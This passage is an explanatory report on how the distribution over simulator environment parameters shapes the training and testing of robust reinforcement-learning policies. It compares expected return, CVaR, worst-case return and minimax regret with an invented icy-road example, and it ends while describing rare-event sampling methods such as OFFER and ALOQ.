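# Choosing the distribution over environment parameters when training and testing robust policies

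## What is a prior over environment parameters?

A prior over environment parameters is a probability distribution over conditions that a controller may meet but cannot observe directly, such as floor friction, wind strength or position sensor error. The idea is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It matters most in robotics, where engineers often train a controller in a simulator and then must decide whether to trust it in the physical world. They choose the prior before training starts, and their choice affects both what the controller learns and what they can learn from testing it.

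### Policies, simulators and hidden conditions

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. An episode is one run of the task. At each step the policy picks an action, the robot's state changes, and a reward scores the outcome. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that has to dock at a station. The state is the robot's position error and velocity, the action is an acceleration, and the reward decreases as the remaining error, speed and effort increase. Because the motion is noisy, the same policy can get different returns from the same starting state. Comparisons between policies therefore use the expected return, the average over all the ways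 an episode could go.

Learning by trial and error usually takes more episodes than a physical robot can supply. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) give the usual reasons for moving to a simulator, a program that implements the physics of the robot and its surroundings: the data come faster, cheaper and with no danger to anyone. Unlike the real world, a simulator also lets an engineer type in the mass of a limb, the friction of a surface, the delay between a command and the motor's response, or the noise level of a sensor.

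Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on this difference. A real robot cannot trigger its own localisation errors (mistakes about where it is), and nobody can choose the wind a real helicopter flies in, but a simulator can easily produce both. Paul et al. call such features "environment variables"; this report uses "environment parameters", written θ. An environment parameter is a feature of the environment that varies between episodes or is uncertain, that the policy does not observe directly, and that a simulator can set. Other authors use "contexts" or "domain parameters". One concrete environment, with every parameter fixed, is called a level, a term from video games.

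In the standard formulation, θ stays constant within an episode and changes only between episodes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this part of the definition. Muratore and colleagues write that drawing the parameters once per episode is the most common approach but has no rigorous theoretical justification. The approach does have a practical justification, because if a simulator redrew the sizes of stacked cubes at every time step, the cubes would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move with nothing pushing it.

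### The expected return under a prior

The prior, p(θ), assigns a probability to each value of θ. At the start of an episode the simulator draws one value from it, and the policy π then acts without being told which. If R(θ, π) is the expected return of π when the parameter has the value θ, the overall score of the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[R(\theta, \pi)\right],$$

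which for a finite list of values is just a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_i p(\theta_i)\, R(\theta_i, \pi)$. This is the objective in Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, and it remains current: *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses the same construction, with dynamics parameters drawn afresh for each episode and an expected return over their distribution.

R(θ, π) averages over the noise in the motion and any random choices the policy makes, with θ held fixed. J then averages R over θ. The designer has some choice about what counts as noise and what belongs to θ. Kirk and colleagues observe that one could in theory treat the simulator's random seed as part of θ, which would leave no noise. They choose not to, reasoning that nobody controls the corresponding randomness in the real world.

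Although π does not take θ as an input, it may still infer something about θ while acting. A policy with memory can detect that the wheels are spinning more than they should and slow down. According to Lee, this requires that the history contain informative measurements and that training teach the policy to use them. If the first informative measurement is the skid itself, any caution has to come before that measurement.

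### An icy road

We use a small example with invented numbers throughout. A self-driving car travels one stretch of road per episode. The only environment parameter is the road surface, which is icy with probability 1% and dry otherwise. The car must commit to a speed before it can tell whether the surface is icy. It can follow one of two policies.

| Policy | Return on a dry road (99%) | Return on an icy road (1%) |
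|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −500 |
| Slow | 6 | 5 |

The −500 stands for a crash. For either policy, J(π) = 0.99 · R(dry, π) + 0.01 · R(icy, π). In this example, ice is what Paul and colleagues call a significant rare event, a low-probability value of θ whose return is extreme enough to change J noticeably.

### Three meanings of "1%"

The formula requires a probability of ice, but it works the same way wherever that number comes from. It could come from at least three sources.

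The number may be a frequency. The road authority has kept records for many winters, and about one trip in a hundred meets ice.

A prior may instead express doubt about a single fixed fact. Suppose the road crosses a bridge that nobody has inspected, and the designers think there is a 1% chance that a leaking pipe keeps the deck frozen all winter. The bridge is then icy on every trip or on none. A more typical case is the friction of one robot's joints, which has a definite value that the engineers do not know. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) allow for this explicitly in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*. Their p(θ) may be known beforehand or estimated from physical trials, and some components of θ may be "simulator parameters whose correct fixed setting is not known with certainty". Muratore and colleagues describe how experiments on the physical robot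 yield an estimate of each parameter and its statistical error, from which an engineer can build a normal distribution.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows why it is legitimate to redraw a fixed quantity at the start of every episode. The paper starts with a prior over whole environments, updates it on the evidence seen in training, and constructs an artificial task. Each episode of this task takes place in one environment drawn from the updated distribution, and the policy isn't told which. If the true environment is a draw from the original prior, the policy's average return in the artificial task equals its expected return at test time. The paper also gives an example in which uncertainty about the environment changes which policy is best. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map, which worked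 perfectly in every zoo it trained on, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If its map-reading succeeds in fewer than 95% of new zoos, it should peek, even though the map shows exactly where the otters are.

The third origin is convenience. The designers have neither records nor an inspection report, but they want the policy to train on some ice, and 1% of episodes seems reasonable. This is common in domain randomisation, which means training on parameter values drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a user who believes that friction is hard to measure, specifies a wide range of values to be safe, and samples it uniformly, which is the most common choice. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) explains that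 if such a range covers the true value, the policy should be able to perform there.

That reasoning concerns only which values the range includes, but J also depends on how much weight each value gets. Suppose a friction coefficient is sampled uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5, so that a quarter of the episodes fall below 0.2. If a cautious designer raises the upper end to 0.9, that share drops to an eighth. Slippery floors then get half the weight, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Lee also warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, report that earlier work tuned these distributions by hand, and that the choice strongly affects how well the policies perform in the real world.

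From a Bayesian perspective, a distribution over simulators can be interpreted as a representation of uncertainty, as Muratore and colleagues remark. However, if researchers picked the range for convenience, interpreting it this way does not make it a considered belief.

### What more data can change

Reliability engineers have standard names for the first two meanings. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not (machine-learning authors usually write "aleatoric"). A century of weather records will establish how often the road is icy, but tomorrow's trip will still carry a 1% risk, so that uncertainty is aleatory. The uncertainty about the pipe is epistemic, because one visit to the bridge will resolve it.

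The meaning of the 1% changes how a test result should be interpreted. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of icy ones is ten under either meaning. If the 1% is a frequency, the car will almost certainly meet ice several times. If it is doubt about the bridge, there is a 99% chance of no icy trips and a 1% chance of a thousand. According to *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, a book on engineering models, a reliability figure with a frequentist reading describes the long-run proportion of systems that will meet the requirement, and it may then be important that the input distributions capture only aleatory uncertainty. If the designer chose the range for convenience, the failure rate is the share of that range on which the policy fails, not a proportion of trips or a measure of anybody's belief about the road.

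Only observations of the world count as "more data" here. A million more simulated episodes drawn from p(θ) will improve the estimate of J but provide no evidence about whether the pipe leaks. Lee therefore recommends first measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical, then randomising to cover the remaining uncertainty, and then testing at both the nominal and held-out settings.

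The two kinds of uncertainty cannot always be separated cleanly. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often coexist and interact in engineering. The icy road is an example. If the 1% comes from one icy trip among a hundred recorded ones, the designers know the frequency of ice only roughly. The classification also depends on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that neither kind is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, a car with a road-temperature sensor can learn to predict part of what looked like pure chance without one.

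Whether more data removes the uncertainty also depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies uncertainty that no amount of data from the deployment distribution can reduce, though a single sample from elsewhere would remove it. If the car's usual route avoids the bridge, its driving logs will never contain evidence about the pipe, however long they grow, so someone has to go to the bridge and check.

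### Four distributions

A project that trains and tests a policy involves four distributions, which can differ. The prior, p(θ), is the one the designers write down, and here it gives ice a probability of 1%. The training distribution, q(θ), supplies the training episodes, and the designers may put ice in half of them so that the policy gets some practice on it. The test distribution supplies the cases in the test set. The deployment distribution is how often each condition occurs in actual use, which the designers do not choose and may not know.

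The literature routinely separates some of these. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution for training and another for evaluation. Kirk and colleagues include a version of the problem in which the learning algorithm may adjust its own training distribution during training. Paul and colleagues (2019) draw training episodes from a deliberately chosen q(θ) but still define the score J over p(θ).

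For the test distribution there is a default, and it comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as captioned photographs. Researchers there usually assume that the training set and the test set are independent draws from one and the same distribution. This is i.i.d. sampling, short for "independent and identically distributed". Applied to a policy, it means drawing n parameter values from the prior, running the policy on each, and averaging:

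$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta_i, \pi), \qquad \theta_i \sim p(\theta).$$

The average is an unbiased estimate of J(π), meaning that its expected value over possible test sets equals J(π), though the estimate from any one test set may be far from it.

Reinforcement learning researchers began drawing training and test environments from the same distribution to replace a worse practice. According to Kirk and colleagues, many older benchmarks evaluated a policy in the exact environment where it had trained, and the resulting policies often failed when an experimenter changed only the random seed. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, is instead to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution from which they came. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls the use of one distribution for both sets a common setting in research on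 generalisation.

An i.i.d. test of this kind will detect a policy that has merely memorised its training levels, but not an error in the prior, because the training and test cases are both drawn from that prior. Test performance is a good measure when the test tasks are close to the eventual use, as they often are in supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues caution that benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning are often very different from the real ones. Their standard example of training and test conditions with different distributions is the move from a simulator to a physical robot.

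## How does the prior decide what counts as a failure?

To choose a policy, designers need both a prior and a criterion, which is a rule that turns a policy's returns at all values of θ into one score. Expected return is the usual criterion in domain randomisation. Work on robust policies often uses conditional value at risk, worst-case return or minimax regret instead. Expected return and conditional value at risk depend on the prior's probabilities, while worst-case return and minimax regret depend only on its support, the values with non-zero probability.

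Most of these ideas are older than reinforcement learning. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect them to the theory of "decisions under ignorance". Randomising uniformly corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Maximising worst-case return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin principle, and minimax regret corresponds to a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951.

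### The four criteria

Expected return is J(π), the average of R(θ, π) weighted by the prior.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst α share of cases. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a definition that also works for a finite list of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(\pi)\, d\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(\pi) = \min\{z : P(R(\theta,\pi) \le z) \ge \gamma\}.$$

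This measure is the average return over the worst cases, added in order from the worst until their probabilities sum to α. If the last case has more probability than needed, only the part needed to reach α counts. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* that the measure equals the expected return at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero.

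Papers differ in their notation and in what they count as a case. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses CVaR at level 0.9 for the hardest 10% of tasks, which is α = 0.1 in the notation used here. Xie and colleagues rank parameter values, as in the formula above. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, rank the returns of single episodes, so an unlucky run on an ordinary floor can also fall in the worst fraction α.

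Worst-case return is the lowest return over a set of values Θ:

$$W(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} R(\theta, \pi).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a zero-sum game in which the designer picks a policy to maximise the return and an adversary picks the environment to minimise it. Here Θ is the support of the prior, although designers can also specify Θ directly, without a prior.

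Regret is the gap between the best return achievable at θ and the return the policy gets there. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} R(\theta, \pi') - R(\theta, \pi), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{MMR}} \in \arg\min_\pi \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{Regret}(\theta, \pi).$$

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition for a finite list of possible environments. The maximum over θ, not the subtraction, removes the probabilities from the objective. If designers averaged the regret over the prior instead, the best achievable returns would contribute the same constant to every policy's score, and policies would rank exactly as they do by expected return.

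### The icy road under each criterion

The fast policy earns 10 on a dry road and −500 on ice, the slow one 6 and 5. If the probability of ice is p, the expected returns are

$$J(\text{fast}) = 10 - 510p, \qquad J(\text{slow}) = 6 - p.$$

They are equal when 509p = 4, so the break-even probability is about 0.79%, or one icy trip in 127. The table gives the scores for probabilities on either side of this value and for a prior that rules out ice. Regret is measured against the return of the better of the two policies, and a lower score is better.

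| Criterion | Ice at 1% | Ice at 0.1% | Ice at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | fast 4.9, **slow 5.99** | **fast 9.49**, slow 6.00 | **fast 10**, slow 6 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | fast −500, **slow 5** | fast −41, **slow 5.9** | **fast 10**, slow 6 |
| Worst-case return | fast −500, **slow 5** | fast −500, **slow 5** | **fast 10**, slow 6 |
| Largest regret | fast 505, **slow 4** | fast 505, **slow 4** | **fast 0**, slow 4 |

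The probability that designers assign to ice determines whether they accept the fast policy's crashes. If they go by expected return, they will reject the policy at 1% ice and choose it at 0.1%, even though the car would then crash on one trip in a thousand. At 0.1%, crashes lower the average return by about half a point per trip, while the extra speed raises it by about four. At 1%, the same kind of crash lowers the average by about five points, which outweighs the gain from speed.

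CVaR over the worst 1% gives a different verdict at 0.1% ice. The worst 1% of cases then consists of all the icy trips, which make up a tenth of it, and enough dry trips to fill the rest. The fast policy scores 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 10 = −41, and the slow one 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. (A common shortcut, the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, would fail here. The 1% quantile of the fast policy is already 10, so the shortcut would average over every trip and return 9.49.)

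*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* explains that CVaR equals the expected return under the most damaging reweighting of the cases, where no case may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 1%, ice can become up to 100 times as likely, capped at a probability of 1. The break-even probability therefore falls by a factor of 100, to about one icy trip in 12,700. At 0.1% ice, CVaR over the worst 10% gives the two policies 4.9 and 5.99, exactly their expected returns at 1% ice. So, for these two policies at least, increasing risk aversion has the same effect as assuming a higher probability of ice.

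Worst-case return and regret do not change at all as ice becomes rarer. They give the same scores at one icy trip in ten and at one in a billion, and then the preferred policy flips when the probability reaches zero. In fact the fast policy wins under all four criteria in the last column. A parameter value with zero probability cannot count as a failure under any of them, however bad the outcome would be. Taking an extremely small α does not help, because the limit of CVaR is what *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) calls the essential infimum, the lowest value after ignoring outcomes of zero probability. (Under a continuous prior every single value has probability zero, so what matters is whether the values around it have any probability between them.)

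Expected return and worst-case return are also sensitive to different mistakes in a range chosen for convenience. In the earlier friction example, raising the top of the range from 0.5 to 0.9 halved the probability of slippery floors. If a policy slips only on those floors, this raises its expected return but doesn't change its worst-case return. Lowering the bottom of the original range from 0.1 to 0.09 moves only 2.4% of the probability below 0.1, but the worst-case return could drop sharply if the robot falls over at 0.09.

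### When averaging is enough

Expected return is the natural choice if the prior is a frequency and the designers care about the total over many trips. It also lets them trade small gains against rare losses consistently. But they might refuse the trade if someone described it to them, and they can't tell from an expected return of 9.49 that a policy crashes on ice every time.

How serious this is depends on the penalty for a crash. If a crash counted as −1,000,000, the break-even probability would be about one icy trip in 250,000. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study an extreme case, in which a controller that fails to stabilise the system receives an infinite penalty. If it fails for any group of parameter values with non-zero probability, its average penalty is also infinite, so averaging already excludes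 it. Most reward functions give a crash a finite penalty, so the number of crashes considered acceptable depends on the prior.

Fujinami and colleagues also compare averaging with minimax regret, a kind of robust control that minimises the largest gap to the optimal cost. Engineers run N experiments on a linear system with unknown parameters and draw a confidence region around their estimate. One controller minimises the average cost over that region, and the other minimises the largest regret. With enough experiments, the averaging controller's excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N, at the best rate any method can achieve. The proven bound for the robust controller also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but with a larger constant. The evidence that the robust controller does worse with plentiful data comes from upper bounds and numerical experiments, and the paper does not prove that this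 disadvantage is unavoidable. With few experiments, the robust controller does better because it can stabilise the system from a coarse estimate. The result suggests that averaging makes most sense when the designers have already narrowed the prior with data.

### Worst cases and where the set ends

An optimal worst-case policy guarantees that the return won't fall below a known level anywhere in Θ, whatever the probabilities are. This appeals to designers who know the range of the parameters and little else. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) repeats the common criticism that worst-case analysis is "overly pessimistic" because it assumes that the environment is working against the agent.

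Suppose the designers add a third policy, which leaves the car in the garage and earns 0 in all conditions. Over dry and icy roads, the slow policy still has the best worst case, at 5. If they then add a freezing storm to Θ, in which the slow policy earns −2 and the fast one −600, the garage policy has the best worst case. The storm's probability doesn't affect this result, so the choice between driving slowly and not driving at all depends only on whether Θ includes the storm.

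Xie and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms. A large set can produce a policy that underperforms everywhere, while a small one may not contain the environment where the robot ends up. In one experiment, a simulated arm inserts a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes all sizes. They compared policies trained to be robust over the whole range of parameters with policies given a narrower set for each task. Even the lowest sampled return was worse with the whole range. For one training method, EPOpt, it was 43.2 with the whole range and 70.6 with narrower sets, and for another it was 33.8 and 68.3. The comparison somewhat favours the narrower sets, since each set also gave the policy information about its task. These methods optimise CVaR at a tuned level rather than the strict worst case.

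A different problem arises when no policy can do well in some condition. Suppose the road is sometimes blocked and both policies then earn −1000. Their worst-case returns are now equal, so the criterion no longer distinguishes a car that crashes on ice from one that doesn't. CVaR can fail in the same way, because if at least 1% of trips meet a blocked road, the worst 1% are all blocked-road trips. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the general argument, which it credits to Dennis and colleagues: an agent has no incentive to earn more on any level than the best return possible on the worst levels. In the paper's experiments, training for the highest worst-case return did not produce policies that performed capably on any level.

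### Choosing α

CVaR avoids both extremes but requires the designer to choose α. Training methods such as EPOpt optimize it by updating the policy only on the α share of sampled environments where it performs worst, and testers can use it as a score. At 0.1% ice, the slow policy scores better when α is below about 12.7% and the fast one scores better above that, so a designer who picks 10% and another who picks 15% will deploy different policies for the same conditions.

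The measured differences can also be large. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tested a planner that ignores risk on a simulated tag game and scored it by the CVaR of its step-by-step costs. Its cost was 14.6 at α = 1 and 167.1 at α = 0.01. The cost of a planner that took α into account stayed near 20 at every α of 0.5 or lower.

The best α differs between experiments. Xie and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the peg task and got the best results at 0.5. They explain that the policy becomes too conservative at very low levels. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), success and safety both improved steadily as the focus narrowed from the worst 90% of episodes to the worst 10%. The paper attributes this to the fact that avoiding danger and finishing the task go together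 in navigation, because a robot that collides with something doesn't reach its goal. On the icy road the two conflict, since the cautious policy gives up four points on every dry trip.

Zeng and Dixit argue that any level chosen in advance is likely to be miscalibrated, because the designers do not know where the robot will walk. They train several policies for a four-legged robot at different levels, then let the robot try them and keep the one with the best returns. The robot found the best policy for an unfamiliar terrain within two minutes of operation. This method works when a bad trial only makes the robot stumble, but a car trying out a fast policy on ice could crash.

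Their training method also combines two criteria, which may suit designers who find a single score too crude. It maximises expected return while requiring CVaR to stay above a threshold β. With α = 1% and β = 0, the fast policy fails this requirement at 0.1% ice, however high its expected return, because its CVaR is −41. The result still depends on the prior, since at 0.001% ice the same policy has a CVaR of 9.49 and passes.

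### What regret needs

On the blocked road, both policies get the best achievable return, −1000, so both have zero regret. Their largest regrets are therefore still 505 for the fast policy and 4 for the slow one. In the storm example, the slow policy's largest regret is also 4, while staying in the garage has a regret of 10 on every dry day, so minimizing the largest regret means choosing to drive slowly.

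Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that every return is clearly a success or a failure, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. They show with an example that expected return lacks this property. In the example, a return of 75 or more is a success. One policy earns 75 in each of five environments. Five specialists each earn 100 in four of the environments and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different one. Under equal probabilities the specialists average 80, so expected return selects one of them, and it fails a fifth of the time. Changing the prior does not help, because under any prior at least one specialist averages 80 or more. The largest regret is 25 for the steady policy and 100 for each specialist.

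The example is a weaker objection to expected return than it seems, because designers who want success can score it as 1 and failure as 0. The steady policy then has the highest expected return under every prior that gives all five environments some probability. The example does show that the returns must distinguish success from failure for the average to reflect the difference.

Regret is hard to compute in practice because it requires the best achievable return at every θ. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy with 100 possible states of the world. This required finding an optimal policy for each state and evaluating every policy in every state, for a total of 10,000 combinations. For a robot, the optimal policy is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues approximate its return with that of a second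 agent trained alongside the first, and regret-based training curricula depend on such approximations. If the second agent is weak, the regret will look smaller than it is.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so it can rank a good policy no higher than a bad one. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a set of mazes that includes two T-shaped ones. The agent cannot tell the two apart, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, which gives a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the regret is never more than 0.9. A policy that solves every ordinary maze and a policy that solves none can therefore have the same largest regret, and the criterion gives no reason to choose between them, even if the T-mazes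 are extremely rare.

*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) found another limitation in an investment problem where θ is the average growth of an asset. The worst-case policy was overly conservative. The minimax-regret policy was less so, because regret gives less weight to growth rates that are bad for every investor. But it specialised in the growth rate it observed early on and failed to adapt when the rate later changed, because the optimisation had treated θ as fixed.

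### A test of pessimistic planning

Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, found that a controller that prepares for the worst coped poorly with errors in its model on one task. In this simulated task, Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. At each step the controller, which is not a trained policy, generates 128 candidate sequences of commands, simulates each for half a second ahead, carries out the first command of the best-scoring one, and then plans again.

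The researchers simulated every candidate in several randomised models, with friction, contact stiffness timing, mass and motor strength drawn from uniform ranges. They scored each candidate by its average, highest (pessimistic) or lowest (optimistic) cost across the models. They used 0, 4, 16, 32 or 64 models and ran 20 trials of seven seconds. In each trial, the controller acted in a fixed, unknown "true" model drawn from the same distribution.

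The pessimistic controller generally did worst, and it got worse as the number of models increased. It often stalled without making real progress. The optimistic controller had the lowest or nearly the lowest mean cost and did best with around 16 models. The averaging controller fell between the two.

The proposed explanation is that few of the commands considered during planning are useful, since most miss the block or push it uselessly. Suppose one candidate has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three models, and another has 4, 4 and 4. The pessimistic controller picks the second, which is reliable but mediocre, and so does the averaging controller, because the first has a mean of 6. The optimistic controller picks the first, and if the push works, the block is in a better place when the next round of planning starts. Adding models makes it more likely that any useful push fails in at least one of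 them, which would explain why the pessimistic controller got worse.

Esteban and colleagues call the work "extremely preliminary". It covers one task and one planning algorithm, without a physical robot, and it did not test CVaR. The published comparison is of mean costs, so it does not establish which controller's worst trial had the lowest cost. In Push-T, a failed push wastes only a moment and the controller can try again. Optimism about ice would be more dangerous, because a car cannot replan after it crashes.

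## How can a policy be trained on cases that random sampling rarely produces?

At 1% ice, the slow policy has the higher expected return, 5.99 against 4.9. But a learning algorithm has to estimate these returns from simulated episodes, and if it draws the road surface from the prior, 99 episodes in 100 will be dry and will favour driving fast. Since a simulator can produce ice on demand, designers can train on a distribution q(θ) that contains more of it. The methods for choosing q(θ) differ mainly in how much designers must know beforehand and in how large a policy they can train.

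### Significant rare events

A rare event is worth oversampling only if it noticeably changes the value of the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) study events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their definition includes such events only if leaving them out of the model would substantially change the policy's value. Paul and colleagues likewise call a rare value of θ significant only if it noticeably changes J(π). The change can be in either direction, so a rare bonus can qualify as well as a rare crash.

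Whether an event is significant depends on the policy. For the fast policy, icy trips contribute −5 to the expected return and dry trips 9.9. For the slow policy, the contributions are 0.05 and 5.94, so ice hardly matters. An event can therefore become significant in the middle of training. A car that has only learned to drive slowly loses almost nothing on ice, and the crashes begin once it has learned to drive fast.

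### Why policy gradients miss them

Most of the methods below build on policy gradients. The gradient of J gives, for each adjustable number in the policy, the rate at which J would change if that number changed. A policy gradient algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates the gradient from the returns, moves the numbers a small step in the direction that should raise J, and repeats. For a finite list of parameter values, the true gradient is a weighted sum,

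$$\nabla J(\pi) = \sum_i p(\theta_i)\, \nabla R(\theta_i, \pi),$$

and a batch drawn from the prior gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Suppose the car's policy has one adjustable number, the probability x of driving fast. The gradient with respect to x is 10 − 6 = 4 on a dry road and −500 − 5 = −505 on ice. The true gradient is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 505 = −1.09, so the algorithm should lower x. But if it uses batches of 25 episodes, about 78% of the batches contain no ice and give estimates of around +4. A batch with one icy episode gives an estimate of around −16. Over many batches, the estimates average out to the true gradient.

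The steps may not average out, though. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, limits how far the policy can move in each update. If all the steps are roughly the same length, the 78 in 100 that move the policy towards driving fast outweigh the rest, and the car learns to drive fast even though the gradient estimates are unbiased.

Paul and colleagues observed a failure of this kind with a simulated robot arm. The arm has to bring its tip close to a target, but some angles of its first joint carry a 5% risk of breaking the joint, which incurs a large penalty. They trained the arm with TRPO and with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, for 2,000 updates of five episodes each. Even if the arm always uses a risky angle, about 77% of these five-episode batches contain no breakage. Both methods solved the task when the joint could not break, but when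 it could, they quickly settled on a poor policy and did not recover in the rest of the 10,000 episodes.

### Oversampling with a correction

The earliest of these methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. The algorithm multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the prior probability of the case divided by its probability in the simulator. If half of the simulated trips are icy, an icy trip gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a dry trip a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average for the fast policy is then 0.5 × 0.02 × (−500) + 0.5 × 1.98 × 10 = 4.9, the same as under the prior.

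Frank and colleagues estimate the value of a fixed policy by combining this correction with temporal-difference learning, which updates a state's estimated value after every step. As it learns, their algorithm also adjusts the simulated rate of the rare event to match the event's share of the policy's value, counting negative contributions as positive. On the icy road, this rule would simulate ice on 5/(5 + 9.9), or about 34%, of trips for the fast policy and on 0.8% for the slow policy, slightly below the natural rate.

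They tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. The links form a tree, so any broken link disconnects part of the network and incurs a large penalty. Each link fails about once every four years on average. The algorithm raised the failure rate to roughly once every 54 days and quickly converged on the value of the policy. Ordinary temporal-difference learning reached the same value only in longer runs, and its estimates varied widely before then. In a second test, on random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001, the ordinary method was given 2,300 simulated steps for each step of the new one and still produced worse estimates.

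To use this method, the designers must know in advance which states belong to the rare event and how probable it is, and the simulator must have a setting that directly controls how often the event occurs.

*OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) is designed to train policies on significant rare events without requiring designers to identify them first. For example, designers may know that a helicopter becomes unstable in a tornado, but not whether tornadoes matter for choosing between policies or which simulator settings would produce one. OFFER alternates between improving the policy with an importance-weighted gradient and adjusting the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of that gradient estimate. Significant rare events contribute a lot to the variance, so the sampling distribution should shift towards them.

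Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the sampling distribution gives no possible outcome zero probability. A badly chosen distribution then slows learning but does not prevent it. In exchange, the algorithm needs a different kind of knowledge. It treats the adjusted simulator as having different transition probabilities, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and weights each episode by

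$$\frac{p(s_1)}{f(s_1)}\prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

where p refers to the original simulator and f to the adjusted one. Many simulators produce the next state without reporting how probable it was, so the designers cannot compute this product. It can also become unstable in long episodes, because a ratio of just 1.05 at each of 100 steps multiplies to a weight of about 131. The difficulty disappears if the parameter affects only the starting state. It also disappears if the simulator draws θ once per episode and records it, because the transition terms then cancel and leave p(θ)/q(θ), but OFFER does not use the weight in this form.

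### ALOQ

Paul and colleagues' Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature (ALOQ) chooses both the policy and the value of θ for each simulator run. It is meant for simulators so slow that the number of runs must be kept small. ALOQ requires the prior and a simulator in which the designers can set θ, but it doesn't need a list of rare events or transition probabilities.

The method first fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to the runs so far. Here the function is the return f(π, θ). For any pair of policy and parameter value, including pairs the simulator has never run, the process gives a predicted return and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near pairs already run and large elsewhere. Averaging the predictions over the prior gives an estimate of the policy's expected return, $\bar f(\pi)$, with its own uncertainty. Computing this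 average takes many predictions but no simulation.

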